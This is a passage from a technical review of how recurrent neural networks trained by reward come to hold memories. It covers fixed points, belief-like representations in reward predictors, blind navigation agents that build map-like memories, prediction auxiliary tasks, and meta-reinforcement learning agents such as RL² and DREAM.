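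The cube keeps the effect of a push from cancelling out. After an upward push, the neuron's recent average rises, so its activity falls slightly below that average for a while. Suppose the input is 1 and the deviation is +0.5 for one step and −0.05 for the next ten. The deviations sum to zero, but their cubes sum to about +0.124. The connection therefore keeps a record of the push, and the reward can use that record to strengthen or weaken the connection.

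In 20 runs, the median network needed 843 trials to get 95 out of 100 right. With longer stimuli and a one-second pause, the median rose to 2,230. Pauses of varying length made learning much harder, though still possible.

The training signal carried more information than the juice a monkey receives, because the reward rose as the network's output got closer to the correct value. The expected reward was also averaged separately for each combination of stimuli, so something outside the network had to track which two stimuli the network had just received. The value network of Song and colleagues doesn't need this outside information, because it predicts reward from the decision network's activity.

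Miconi then trained decoding probes to read the first stimulus from the network's activity at different times. A probe trained and tested at the same moment did well throughout the pause. But a probe trained during the first stimulus performed at or below chance during the second. The network kept the information while changing the pattern that carried it, and recordings from monkeys show a similar change. By the end of the trial, the network had largely lost the identities of the stimuli and kept only the answer, "same" or "different".

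A state intervention is harder to design when the code for a memory changes over time. Utsunomiya and Shibata could look for neurons that represented goal 1 or goal 2 throughout the drive. In a network like Miconi's, experimenters who wanted to swap the memory halfway through the pause would have to copy the activity from the same moment of another trial, because the pattern from an earlier moment would represent something else.

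### Fixed points and oscillations

A fixed point is a state that the network stays in as long as its input does not change. The single neuron with positive feedback settles at either +0.86 or −0.86, and both values are fixed points. Each is stable, since the neuron returns to it after a small disturbance.

One fixed point cannot store a choice, because every earlier state leads to the same place. Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other can create a second. Let *a* and *b* be the activity of the two groups, and let negative values count as zero:

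*a*(now) = 0.5*a* − *b* + 1,  *b*(now) = 0.5*b* − *a* + 1,

where *a* and *b* on the right are the values one step before. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the first equation gives 2 again, and the second gives −1, which counts as 0. The state *a* = 0, *b* = 2 lasts in the same way. The input is identical in both cases, so the network's state records which group won.

A network could represent a quantity on a scale, such as a frequency, with a row of neighbouring fixed points instead of two separate ones. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* describes both arrangements as possible mechanisms for making decisions and gathering evidence.

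In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) asked whether training by reward leads to different arrangements from training on correct answers. They trained plain networks of 250 units to judge whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated, and to answer after a delay. They trained some networks by reward, using an actor-critic method, and others on labelled answers, stopping at 95% accuracy in both cases.

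To see what each network had learned, they kept the stimulus on until the activity settled. In some cases it reached a fixed point, and in others it kept oscillating quasi-periodically, going through similar cycles without ever repeating exactly. Such oscillations arise when a small deviation from the fixed point grows while rotating around that point, until some units switch on or off and limit its growth. An oscillation can still carry information if different stimuli lead to different cycles.

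| | Trained by reward | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activity with the stimulus held on | Fixed points, and many oscillations when the evidence was weak | Almost always fixed points |
| Effect of a wider range of starting weights | Many more oscillations | Very little |
| Groups of neurons for positive and negative evidence | About equal in size | Usually unequal |

The reward-trained networks held the final decision in two stable fixed points. Accuracy rose above one half at about the time these fixed points and the two opposing groups of neurons appeared. The connections resembled those in the example above, with excitation within each group and inhibition between them.

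The evidence that oscillations served as memory is weaker. Kononov and colleagues found them while the stimulus was still present, before the network needed to remember it. They believe the oscillations help the network combine evidence, but acknowledge that they have not tested this by suppressing the oscillations. The effect of the starting weights also allows a simpler explanation. A network with larger starting weights may already tend to oscillate, and reward training may preserve that tendency, whereas training on correct answers may remove it.

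The comparison also does not isolate reward as the cause of the oscillations, because the reward-trained networks explored by choosing actions at random and learned with the help of a critic. Kononov and colleagues note that they used only one training method of each kind, so another reward-based method might produce fewer oscillations.

### Networks trained only to predict reward

Goto and Shibata's networks remembered the position of a branch because doing so improved their reward predictions. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, studied this kind of memory in networks that take no actions.

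They simulated two tasks that mice had learned. In both, an odour comes before a drop of liquid, which arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one task the reward always comes, and in the other it fails to come on 10% of trials. With omissions, the longer the mouse waits, the less likely it is that a reward is still on its way. The best estimate of such a hidden condition, given everything observed so far, is called a belief. When half of the possible rewards would already have arrived, the belief that one is still coming is

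(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

After 90% of them would have arrived, it is about 0.47.

This explains a difference in the responses of the mice's dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles a temporal-difference error. When the reward always came, the neurons responded less to a late reward than to an early one, because the mouse expected the reward more as the wait went on. When the reward sometimes failed to come, they responded more to a late reward.

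Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks of 50 gated units on each task, using only temporal-difference errors. The networks' errors showed the same opposite patterns and nearly matched those of a model that calculates the beliefs exactly. The beliefs consist of 25 numbers, one for each possible state of the task, whereas each network was trained to output only one. A linear probe still recovered 61% of the variation in the beliefs in the first task and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% for untrained networks.

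Networks with only two units predicted reward just as well, but their activity matched the beliefs much less closely, so these figures do not show that a network needs beliefs. Hennig and colleagues also found that a network with well-chosen starting weights could predict reward accurately when they trained only its final readout. A probe could also decode beliefs well from this network, because its hidden state retained enough information about recent inputs.

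Trained networks differed more reliably from untrained ones in how their activity changed over time. Between trials, a network's activity rested at a fixed point that corresponds to waiting for the next odour. In the task with omissions, an odour moved the activity away from this point, and it returned shortly after the last moment a reward could arrive. In the untrained networks with well-chosen weights, the return took about 200 steps, compared with 15 for the exact beliefs.

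The networks that had always received a reward provide a small test of what happens the first time an expected reward fails to come. Ten of the 12 had only one fixed point, so their activity eventually returned to it, though at varying speeds. The other two had a second fixed point, where their activity could stay indefinitely if no reward came. Training never included a missing reward, so these differences must have been by-products. The 2008 robot's return could have arisen in a similar way, although these networks received the reward as an input and did not have to steer anything.

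The networks did not always need a true fixed point to hold a memory. In another task, blocks of five trials gave either small or large rewards, and the network had to remember which kind of block it was in. In the network that Hennig and colleagues examined closely, activity settled into one of two states between trials. These states stayed distinct for at least as long as the longest pause between trials in training, but they merged if the next odour was delayed long enough.

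### Learning a delay with random feedback

These networks still learned by backpropagation through time. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, a later eLife paper, removes the two features hardest to reconcile with how a brain works.

The first is the backward pass. The new rule updates the weights at every step, using only the effect of the previous step. Temporal-difference errors can still link a cue to a later reward over many trials, as they do in the corridor.

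The second is the reading weight. In the corridor example, the change to the writing weight *u* depended on the reading weight *v*. In the brain model, the reading weights belong to connections in a different region, the striatum, so they aren't available at connections in the cortex. The new rule replaces each reading weight with a fixed random number. If a neuron's random number is positive, a positive error increases the neuron's activity, and a more active neuron then gets a larger reading weight. Over many trials, the reading weights come to point in roughly the same direction as the random numbers, so the rule can use the random numbers instead.

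In the basic test, a reward followed a cue after three steps, each representing half a second. Networks of seven units trained with random feedback learned to predict the reward, though fewer runs succeeded than when the feedback used the true reading weights. With 25 or more units, random feedback did slightly better than the true weights. Requiring the activity, the reading weights and the random feedback weights to be zero or positive generally helped further, because the reading and feedback weights then pointed in similar directions from the start.

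Prediction errors grew as the delay increased from three steps to six. Even the longest delay was far shorter than the 50 steps of Bakker's corridor, and the journal's editors describe the tasks as "relatively simple". The study also extends the method to choices. Networks with enough units learned to choose a large reward after two steps over a small one after one step, while untrained networks tended to take the small one.

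### What a match with brain recordings can show

Resemblances like these show that reward is enough to produce some brain-like activity. The networks of Hennig and colleagues, for example, reproduced the dopamine responses without being trained to do so. Before that work, one could take those responses as a sign that some part of the brain explicitly calculates beliefs.

It is much harder to conclude that the brain learned the same way. Networks trained on correct answers had already reproduced features of the same prefrontal recordings, and Song and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that backpropagation through time produces such realistic activity. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a broader version of this problem. If networks with different designs and training goals all come to resemble the brain, we cannot tell from the resemblance which aspect of their design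 or training is responsible.

Conversely, identical training can produce different networks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks that shared every training setting. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) found the same on another task and recommends checking many independent runs. A network that matches a recording may therefore be one of several solutions, and the brain may use another.

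Extra constraints can narrow the range of solutions a network might learn. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that in simple linear networks, many arrangements of weights can perform the same function, but a penalty on large weights leaves only one. It also cites networks that learned to track their position and developed the same kind of circuit that researchers had found in the fly brain.

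In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) question how much we can learn about the motor cortex from a network with random starting weights, since the motor cortex has already learned a wide range of movements before an animal meets a laboratory task. Codol, Krishna and colleagues (2025) compared learning from reward with learning from correct answers as explanations of how movement circuits develop during this earlier learning, and favour reward in their title, *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*.

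More informative tests use predictions on which the models disagree. If the cortex learns the way the networks of Hennig and colleagues do, its response to an odour should last longer in the task where the reward always comes than in the task where it sometimes doesn't. If the cortex works like an untrained network with a trained readout, the response should be about the same in both tasks.

Experimenters can also intervene in the animal's brain, as Utsunomiya and Shibata did in their robot's network. When experimenters inactivated the prefrontal cortex of mice in the task with omissions, the dopamine responses became similar to those in the task without omissions. The mice seemed to have lost the belief that the reward might not come, but they could still estimate when it would come as well as before. Hennig and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot explain this separation, because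 it handles both kinds of uncertainty in a single layer.

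## Navigation agents that build a map without seeing

The networks described so far had to remember a turn, a frequency or a visit to a switch. An agent crossing an unfamiliar building must remember more, including where it met walls and which rooms were dead ends. Roboticists have usually given such agents a separate mapping program, but by 2020, agents with only general-purpose neural networks could reach a given point in a new building almost every time. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) asked whether these agents build their own maps. They removed the agent's vision so that it couldn't find its way by landmarks.

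### The task and its reward

The agent starts at a random spot in a simulated copy of a real building and receives the coordinates of a goal, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

At every step the agent senses its position and heading relative to where it started, without noise. It also receives its previous action and a signal that shows when the goal is less than half a metre away. Without that signal, it did not learn to stop reliably. It has no camera or touch sensor, so it can find a wall only by walking into it.

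The network is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Wijmans and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic method on 483 scanned scenes, for about two billion steps. They tested it in 18 new scenes, where it reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Its efficiency, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, averaged 62.9%, with failures counted as zero. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even with outside help in choosing between left and right.

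The reward for every action except stopping is

reward = *d*(before) − *d*(after) − 0.001,

where *d* is the length in metres of the shortest walkable route to the goal. Stopping at the goal earns 2.5. Suppose the goal is 2 metres ahead behind a wall, and the only way round leads through a door behind the agent. A step towards the door earns 0.249, while a step towards the wall costs 0.251.

This still counts as training by reward alone, but the reward depends on the building's true floor plan and gives the learning algorithm far more guidance than a single reward on arrival would. The agent did not have to discover, from a success many steps later, that walking away from the goal is sometimes right. But it never receives the reward as an input and gets none during testing, so it can't use the reward to find its way in a new building.

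### How far back the memory goes

The agent always knows its own position and the goal's, so it needs memory only because there are walls in the way. To measure how much memory it uses, Wijmans and colleagues restarted the trained network from a blank hidden state at every step and let it process only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the network could use observations from about the last 1,000 steps, in which the agent walks 89 metres on average.

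The trained network had never worked with such a limit, which could exaggerate the effect, so Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed memory length from the start. These agents did better than the original network at a given length, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers could train, they did not match unlimited memory.

The main agent was trained on stretches of 256 steps, so its error signals probably reached no further back than that. It could still learn to use older information because the progress reward makes even short memories useful. An agent that remembers a wall for twenty steps wastes fewer moves, and the same way of storing walls can keep working over longer periods. Bakker's pole-balancing agents had a similar advantage over those in the corridor.

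The main agent succeeded in new buildings, where it could not rely on floor plans memorized during training, so any information it had about their particular layouts had to be in its hidden state. In a separate experiment, an agent that could memorize its floor plan, because it was trained in a single building with fixed coordinates, took almost perfect routes there but failed every time in new buildings.

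### Bumps, past positions and floor plans

If the agent tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual, it has probably hit something. A linear probe predicted from the hidden state, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy. The activity of these ten fell into four clusters, one for collisions, one for free forward movement and two for turns.

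The agent has no touch sensor, so the network must have detected collisions from the agent's movements. But a signal for the latest collision isn't a map, and Wijmans and colleagues did not silence these ten units to test whether the agent depended on them.

Another probe estimated where the agent had been earlier in the walk. For positions 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received a hidden state from a different walk, so it had not relied only on how agents typically move.

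The probe made larger errors for excursions, in which the agent went off and came back in a rough loop. The hidden state therefore kept less information about the parts of the walk that had not brought the agent closer to the goal.

A third probe used the final hidden state to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the drawn and true plans averaged 32.5% of the area covered by either, compared with 12.5% when the probe received states from an untrained network moved along the same paths. Some of the detail comes from patterns the probe learned about how buildings are laid out. For example, when the agent had followed one wall, the probe often added a parallel wall to make a corridor. But the probe could learn these patterns with either network, so the difference must come from how training changed the agent's hidden state.

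### A second agent inherits the memory

A probe can find information that is useless for navigation, so Wijmans and colleagues gave the first agent's final hidden state to a second agent, which started at the same place and had to reach the same goal. The second agent had the same sensors and network design, but they trained its weights separately to use the inherited state. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

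Some of this gain does not come from memory. The comparison excludes the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed, which would by itself raise the first agent's own score to about 66%. Two control groups give a fairer comparison. One started with a blank hidden state, and the other inherited the state of an untrained network that had followed the first agent's path. Both scored about 13 points lower than the agents that inherited a trained network's state.

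The blank state rules out the second agent's extra training as the explanation. The untrained network shows that not every LSTM retains enough of the walk to be useful. It also helps answer how much of the memory came from the starting weights, which Utsunomiya and Shibata's experiment left open. In the blind agent, the random starting weights alone provided no useful memory of the building, so training by reward must have taught the network to hold this information as well as to use it.

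The inherited state was equally useful for walking from the goal back to the start, so it can't have been just a list of moves to repeat. The second agent also left out many of the first agent's excursions. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on the way back. These distances are only one or two forward steps, which suggests that the second agent mostly skipped loops and cut corners. They are weaker evidence that it could plan routes through unexplored rooms.

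In the 2008 robot experiment, the same network carried on with a swapped memory state, whereas here a different network had learned to use the first agent's state. The shorter routes show that the state contained useful knowledge of the building, but not that the first agent could have used all of it. The evidence that the first agent relied on its long memory comes from the tests that limited that memory.

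### Why vision may make a map harder to find

Wijmans and colleagues also looked for floor plans in the memory of an agent with a depth camera, with mixed results. The overlap with the true plan was slightly lower for the trained network than for an untrained one (40.1% against 42.9%), but the trained network scored higher (61.8% against 53.1%) on a measure that gives walkable and blocked areas equal weight. The researchers suggest that vision allows simpler solutions, so the agent may have less need for a detailed map.

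The sighted agent also has a harder memory problem. All of the blind agent's position readings use the same coordinates, so it can store a bump at the place where it happened. A camera shows a wall at a distance and angle that change whenever the agent moves. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory*, found that LSTMs and GRUs remember sequences well but struggle to combine views from different positions. Units redesigned to do this improved long-range navigation by 23.5% overall.

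### Learning to predict before learning from reward

Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, began by training a recurrent network on prediction instead of reward. Their agent moves through a T-shaped maze with coloured walls. It sees the colours around it but does not sense its position. Halfway to the junction, it hears a low tone for left or a high tone for right.

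At first, the experimenters choose the agent's route, and an LSTM network learns to predict the next wall colours. The route always takes the turn indicated by the tone, so the network has to remember the tone to predict the colours beyond the junction. The agent then starts choosing its own turns and learns from reward by Q-learning, while the prediction training continues. If it turns correctly, it hears the tone again further on. If it doesn't hear the tone, it can turn back. By the end of training, it no longer turns back.

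Jude and Hennig compared four ways of training the network:

| Training | Result on the reward task |
|---|---|
| Prediction first, then reward and prediction together | Perfect, after the fewest trips through the maze |
| Reward alone | Perfect, after more than twice as many trips |
| Reward and prediction together from the start | Solved, after about three times as many trips |
| Prediction first, then reward alone | Slowest, and less likely to find the best route |

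The network therefore didn't need prediction to remember the tone. Prediction made learning faster, but only when the network trained on prediction before reward, and then on both together. When the prediction training stopped, the network quickly lost what it had learned about the maze.

One kind of activity did depend on training the network to predict. When the experimenters paused the trained agent at the junction, the location that a probe read from its hidden state moved ahead of the agent, down the arm indicated by the tone, then down the other arm, and then down the first arm again. Neurons in rats show similar sweeps at decision points. The sweeps across both arms appeared when the network trained on reward and prediction together, with or without the earlier prediction phase, but never when it learned the reward task by Q-learning alone.

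The sweeps may not mean that the agent is considering its options. The task does not require them, since the network trained by reward alone also learned to choose perfectly. Jude and Hennig did not disrupt the sweeps to see whether the agent's choice would change.

### Which memories need a prediction task

The blind agent received its position at every step, so its success doesn't show that reward can teach a network to keep track of position. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents that had to track their own position. The agents searched for food and water in a large arena while avoiding predators, and saw only their immediate surroundings. The agents' GRU network learned from reward, but it also learned to output its position relative to the start, using the true position as the target.

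With the added position training, a linear probe could read the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Without it, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Their movement patterns changed little. Reward was apparently enough to produce much of the foraging behaviour, but not a position memory that a linear probe could find. The added training supplied the correct positions, so this doesn't show that learning to predict sensations would have been enough to produce such a memory. Other networks do learn spatial codes from prediction. The one in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) learned to predict its next observation from distorted observations and movement signals, and developed units like the brain's place cells, which respond at particular locations, and grid cells,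 which respond at regularly spaced ones.

Allchin (2026) tested more directly when reward is enough in *When Does Reward Teach State*. In one task, the agent sees a sequence of 0s and 1s. It chooses about half of them, and the rest are random. It gets a reward if the sequence ends with an even number of 1s. The best agent tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so it wins whenever it chooses the last symbol. When the last symbol is random, it wins half the time. Overall it wins 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that chooses randomly.

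A GRU trained on correct answers tracked the count perfectly. With only the final reward, the best training method brought a probe's accuracy to 13 to 20 percentage points above guessing, out of a possible 46 or so. Learning is hard because a single later random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, which hides an earlier choice's effect on the reward. When Allchin added rewards based on the best achievable chance of success after each step, the gain rose to 30 points. Like the blind agent's progress reward, these rewards use information the agent never sees. This suggests that the blind agent may have depended heavily on its progress reward, although Wijmans and colleagues did not test a reward for arrival alone.

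Allchin then generated 153 new tasks. In 103 of them, no symbol merges two different situations, so the network can never discard what came before. In 86 of those 103, the probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. This also happened in 20 of the other 50 tasks, where some symbols do merge situations.

Predicting the next input helped only if that input revealed something about the hidden situation. In a harder counting task, Allchin added a signal that showed the true situation 10% of the time and was random otherwise. Training the network to predict this signal raised the probe's gain over guessing from 38 points to 47. On longer sequences, the agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.80 of the best possible. When the signal was always random, predicting it added nothing. In Jude and Hennig's maze, the wall colours beyond the junction depended on the tone, so predicting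 them could train the network to remember the tone.

Prediction can also help a network discard details it no longer needs. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose memory learned from reward with agents whose memory learned only by predicting observations and rewards. In one task, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger, and can accept a small penalty to listen for unreliable hints. To decide well, it needs only the current probability that the tiger is behind each door, so it can forget the individual hints.

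Both kinds of agent came close to the best possible score in the easier versions, but the predictive agents' memory matched these probabilities more closely. When the tiger could move and the hints were least reliable, only the predictive agents came close to the best score. Training their memory on reward as well brought no consistent improvement.

Training on many different goals may partly replace a prediction task. Suppose an action leads to place A with unknown probability *P* and otherwise to place B, and earns nothing immediately. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 for the current goal, the action's value is

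*Q* = γ · *P*.

Anyone who knows *Q* and the discount γ can therefore calculate *P*. With more possible destinations, it takes more goals to work out all the probabilities. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher and Fellows (2026) proved that agents trained to estimate values for a rich enough set of rewards implicitly contain an accurate model of their environment. They extracted such a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to different positions. A new policy trained only in this model came close to the best performance on goals involving speed, which the original agent had never practised. *General agents contain world models* (2025) derives a similar result from an agent's choices instead of its value estimates.

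The blind agent also had a new goal in every episode, which may have encouraged it to learn general facts about moving through buildings. But the proof by Letcher and Fellows covers environments whose full state the agent can observe. The model it guarantees is learned over the whole of training, whereas the blind agent's map describes a building it entered only a few hundred steps earlier.

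## Agents trained on many tasks that seek information and adapt

The blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues used its hidden state to learn about a new building, but never received its rewards as input. In 2016, two groups gave recurrent networks their rewards as input and trained them on many related tasks. The trained networks could then learn from success and failure in a new task without changing their weights. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning process produces another.

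In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained LSTM networks with an actor-critic method. At every step, the network received its last action and the reward that followed. Each episode presented a new task from the same family, and they reset the hidden state at the start. After training, they froze the weights, so any improvement during a test episode had to come from the hidden state.

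Their simplest task was a two-armed bandit, in which the agent chooses 100 times between two options ("arms") that each give a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. After 20,000 training episodes, a network with 48 units lost less potential reward on new bandits than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods. It lost more than the Gittins index, the optimal strategy for this problem. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings. Without the reward input, the network performed at chance because it could remember its choices but not their rewards.

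### When the better arm changes

In a harder version, the arms' chances of paying add up to 1 and change during the episode. To see what a good agent should do, suppose the better arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the arms swap roles with a probability of 5% after each trial. (These numbers are illustrative.) Let *b* be the probability that the left arm is better, given everything so far. After each outcome, the agent should update *b* to a new value *P* by Bayes' rule, then allow for a possible swap:

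*b*(next) = 0.95*P* + 0.05(1 − *P*).

For example, if *b* is 0.92 and the left arm fails to pay, then

*P* = (0.92 × 0.2) / (0.92 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.8) ≈ 0.74,

and *b*(next) ≈ 0.72. In the run below, the arms swap after the third trial.

| Trial | Better arm | *b* before the choice | Choice | Reward | *b* for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.50 | Left | 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Left | 0.77 | Left | 1 | 0.89 |
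| 3 | Left | 0.89 | Left | 1 | 0.92 |
| 4 | Right | 0.92 | Left | 0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | Right | 0.72 | Left | 0 | 0.41 |
| 6 | Right | 0.41 | Right | 1 | 0.18 |
| 7 | Right | 0.18 | Right | 0 | 0.47 |
| 8 | Right | 0.47 | Right | 1 | 0.21 |

The agent stays with the left arm after the first failure, which could be bad luck, and switches after the second. On trial 7 the right arm fails by chance, but the agent stays with it. If the arms swapped with 30% probability instead, *b* would reach only 0.65 after the three early wins. The first failure would lower it to 0.43, and the agent should switch at once.

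A good agent therefore reacts more strongly to a surprise when the arms change often. Wang and colleagues mixed episodes with slow and fast changes without telling the network which kind it was in. They compared it with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which moves an estimate *V* part of the way towards each new reward *r*:

*V*(new) = *V* + α(*r* − *V*).

The network lost less reward than this rule did with its best fixed α, 0.5. When the rule was fitted to the network's own choices, the fitted α was higher in the fast-changing episodes. Since the weights were fixed, the hidden state must have carried some information about how quickly the arms had been changing. The fit wasn't perfect, so the network probably followed a somewhat different rule.

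One task was based on Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. The agent saw two unfamiliar images, one worth 1 and the other −1, and chose between them up to ten times while they changed sides at random. After the first trial, a trained agent always chose the rewarded image, even if it had picked the wrong one first. Training was unreliable, however. With the best settings, 43% of runs with a two-layer LSTM reached top performance, compared with 26% of runs with a single layer.

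### Keeping the hidden state between episodes

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently developed nearly the same method. They kept the hidden state from one episode to the next as long as the task stayed the same, and trained the network on the total reward across these episodes. Searching in the first episode could therefore increase the reward in the second. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this gives the agent a reason to explore even though no part of the reward is for exploring.

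In one experiment, a GRU agent received camera images from a small random maze and searched for the same target in two episodes. Its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. In 92% of mazes, the second route was no longer than the first. When the researchers ran the agent for more than the two episodes used in training, its routes lengthened slightly, to about 43 steps. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched for it again. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the starting weights.

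In a bandit experiment with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network trained by reward earned 439 on average, compared with 464 for an approximation of the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it performed just as well. The network could therefore store and use the necessary information, but training by reward had not found the best way to do so.

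### Giving up reward to get information

When two arms' reward probabilities add up to 1, pulling either arm is equally informative, so the agent never has to give up reward to learn more. Wang and colleagues designed another bandit in which the agent does have to give up reward to learn more. Of its eleven arms, one gives a reward of 5 and nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the arm that gives 5.

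An ordinary arm earns 1.4 on average on the first pull, and the eleventh arm only 0.55. But an agent that starts with the eleventh can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, so it averages 20.55 in total. Trying the ordinary arms one by one averages 11 over the five pulls. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the best one. It learned this strategy from reward alone, although the researchers made it easier by giving each possible reward its own input unit.

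An untrained agent pulls the eleventh arm by accident about once in eleven tries, and needs only one more action to use the information it gets. Learning is much harder if getting the information and using it both take many steps. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because exploring brings no reward until the agent can use what it finds, and the agent can't learn to use information it hasn't found. Todd and colleagues found a similar problem in storing and using a cue.

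The hardest test is a 3D room with a sign that says "blue", "red" or "green". The agent starts on the far side of a barrier and sees the room through a camera. It gets one episode to explore and another to collect an object. Its instructions specify a key or a block, but only the sign gives the colour. The agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting the right object, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for collecting nothing.

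Let *q* be the probability that the agent picks the right object. Its expected reward for picking one is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

If the agent knows the shape and guesses the colour, *q* is 1/3 and it loses 1/3 on average, so it does better to leave the objects alone. But an agent that never picks up an object gains nothing from reading the sign. Even after the agent has read the sign, picking up an object earns a positive reward on average only once *q* exceeds 1/2, and to raise *q* that far the agent must practise both reading and picking.

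Three methods that train exploring and collecting together had this difficulty. Their agents did not learn to read the sign, stayed away from the objects, and earned close to 0 reward. One of the methods also used a number that identified each training problem, so this information was not enough by itself.

The method of Liu and colleagues, DREAM, uses these problem numbers to train the two skills separately:

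1. An encoder turns the problem number into a code. One policy receives the code and learns from the task reward which object to collect, without needing the sign.
2. A penalty on the code removes details that this policy doesn't need.
3. A second, recurrent policy explores. A decoder predicts the code from what this policy has seen, and the policy gets a reward whenever the prediction improves.
4. In a new problem, the collecting policy uses the decoder's prediction instead of the code.

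The reward for each exploring step is

(error before the step) − (error after the step) − *c*,

where the errors are squared distances between the predicted and true codes, and *c* is a small cost that encourages short searches. Suppose the codes for the three colours all lie at a distance of 1 from their average. Before the agent sees the sign, the best prediction is the average, with an error of 1. Once the decoder has learned to interpret the sign, the error drops to nearly 0 when the sign comes into view. That step earns about 1, whether or not the agent can already fetch the right object.

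Only DREAM learned to read the sign and solve the task. In a cooking task, it checked what was in each fridge before following a recipe, and it earned 3.8 times as much reward as a variant of RL², which checked the fridges only some of the time. In another task, only some buses led to useful places. Without the penalty on the code, DREAM wasted its exploration on the useless buses.

However, DREAM does not learn from reward alone. It uses the problem numbers as labels and rewards its exploring policy for gathering information. Its success shows that a recurrent policy can learn to gather information when it is rewarded directly for doing so. The other methods' failure doesn't rule out learning this from the final reward, since the eleven-armed bandit agent did so on a much shorter task.

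*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) argues that some agents trained on total reward will never learn to explore, however long they train. In its example, the first arm of a bandit gives more reward than the others do on average, but less than the best one. Until the agent has learned to exploit a good arm, trying the others only lowers its reward, so it learns to stay with the first. The paper's proposed solution also uses two policies, one trained to earn reward and the other trained only to gather information for the first.

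Agents can also explore and then fail to use what they found. *METTA* (2026) describes two comparison agents that made little use of earlier episodes in a maze with rare rewards. The paper's own agent, which has an added memory for past episodes, explored more widely at first and then headed more directly for the goal.

### Wiping the memory between attempts

According to *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), researchers in this field now use transformers more often than recurrent networks. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (October 2026) compares the two on four tasks. One is the corridor with a cue at the start, and another requires counting cards. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and a door that stay in the same places. In MazeRunner, it must reach three goals in order in an unfamiliar maze with shuffled controls.

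The agents differ mainly in their memory. One uses a GRU. A full-history transformer keeps a record of every step, and a sliding-window version keeps the last 40. Memo, an earlier method, adds a new summary every 32 steps or so and keeps all the old ones. The study's own design, recurrent summary memory (RSM), keeps up to 32 recent steps and one fixed-size summary, which it rewrites each time it reaches that limit. Each new summary depends on the previous one, which makes the memory recurrent. Every agent trained for 8 million steps, with three runs of each, and was then tested on new tasks with its weights fixed.

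On Key-to-Door, each agent that carried memory through the task raised its success rate from about 15% on the first attempt to over 80% by the ninth. A version of RSM that cleared its summary every 32 steps stayed near its starting rate. The agents had trained with repeated attempts in the same room, so they could learn from reward to remember where the key was.

MazeRunner training included only one attempt per maze. In a longer test, the experimenters restarted the agent in the same maze whenever it reached the third goal or ran out of time, for 4,000 steps in all. They either kept its memory or wiped it at every restart. The table gives the number of goals it reached in the first and last 500 steps.

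| Agent | Memory kept: first → last | Memory wiped: first → last |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 17.6 → 19.1 | 14.9 → 15.7 |
| RSM | 25.0 → 26.6 | 21.4 → 22.2 |
| RSM, summary cleared every 32 steps | 18.4 → 19.2 | 17.7 → 18.2 |
| Memo | 19.5 → 1.8 | 21.1 → 22.2 |
| Full-history transformer | 8.4 → 0.8 | 3.6 → 0.7 |

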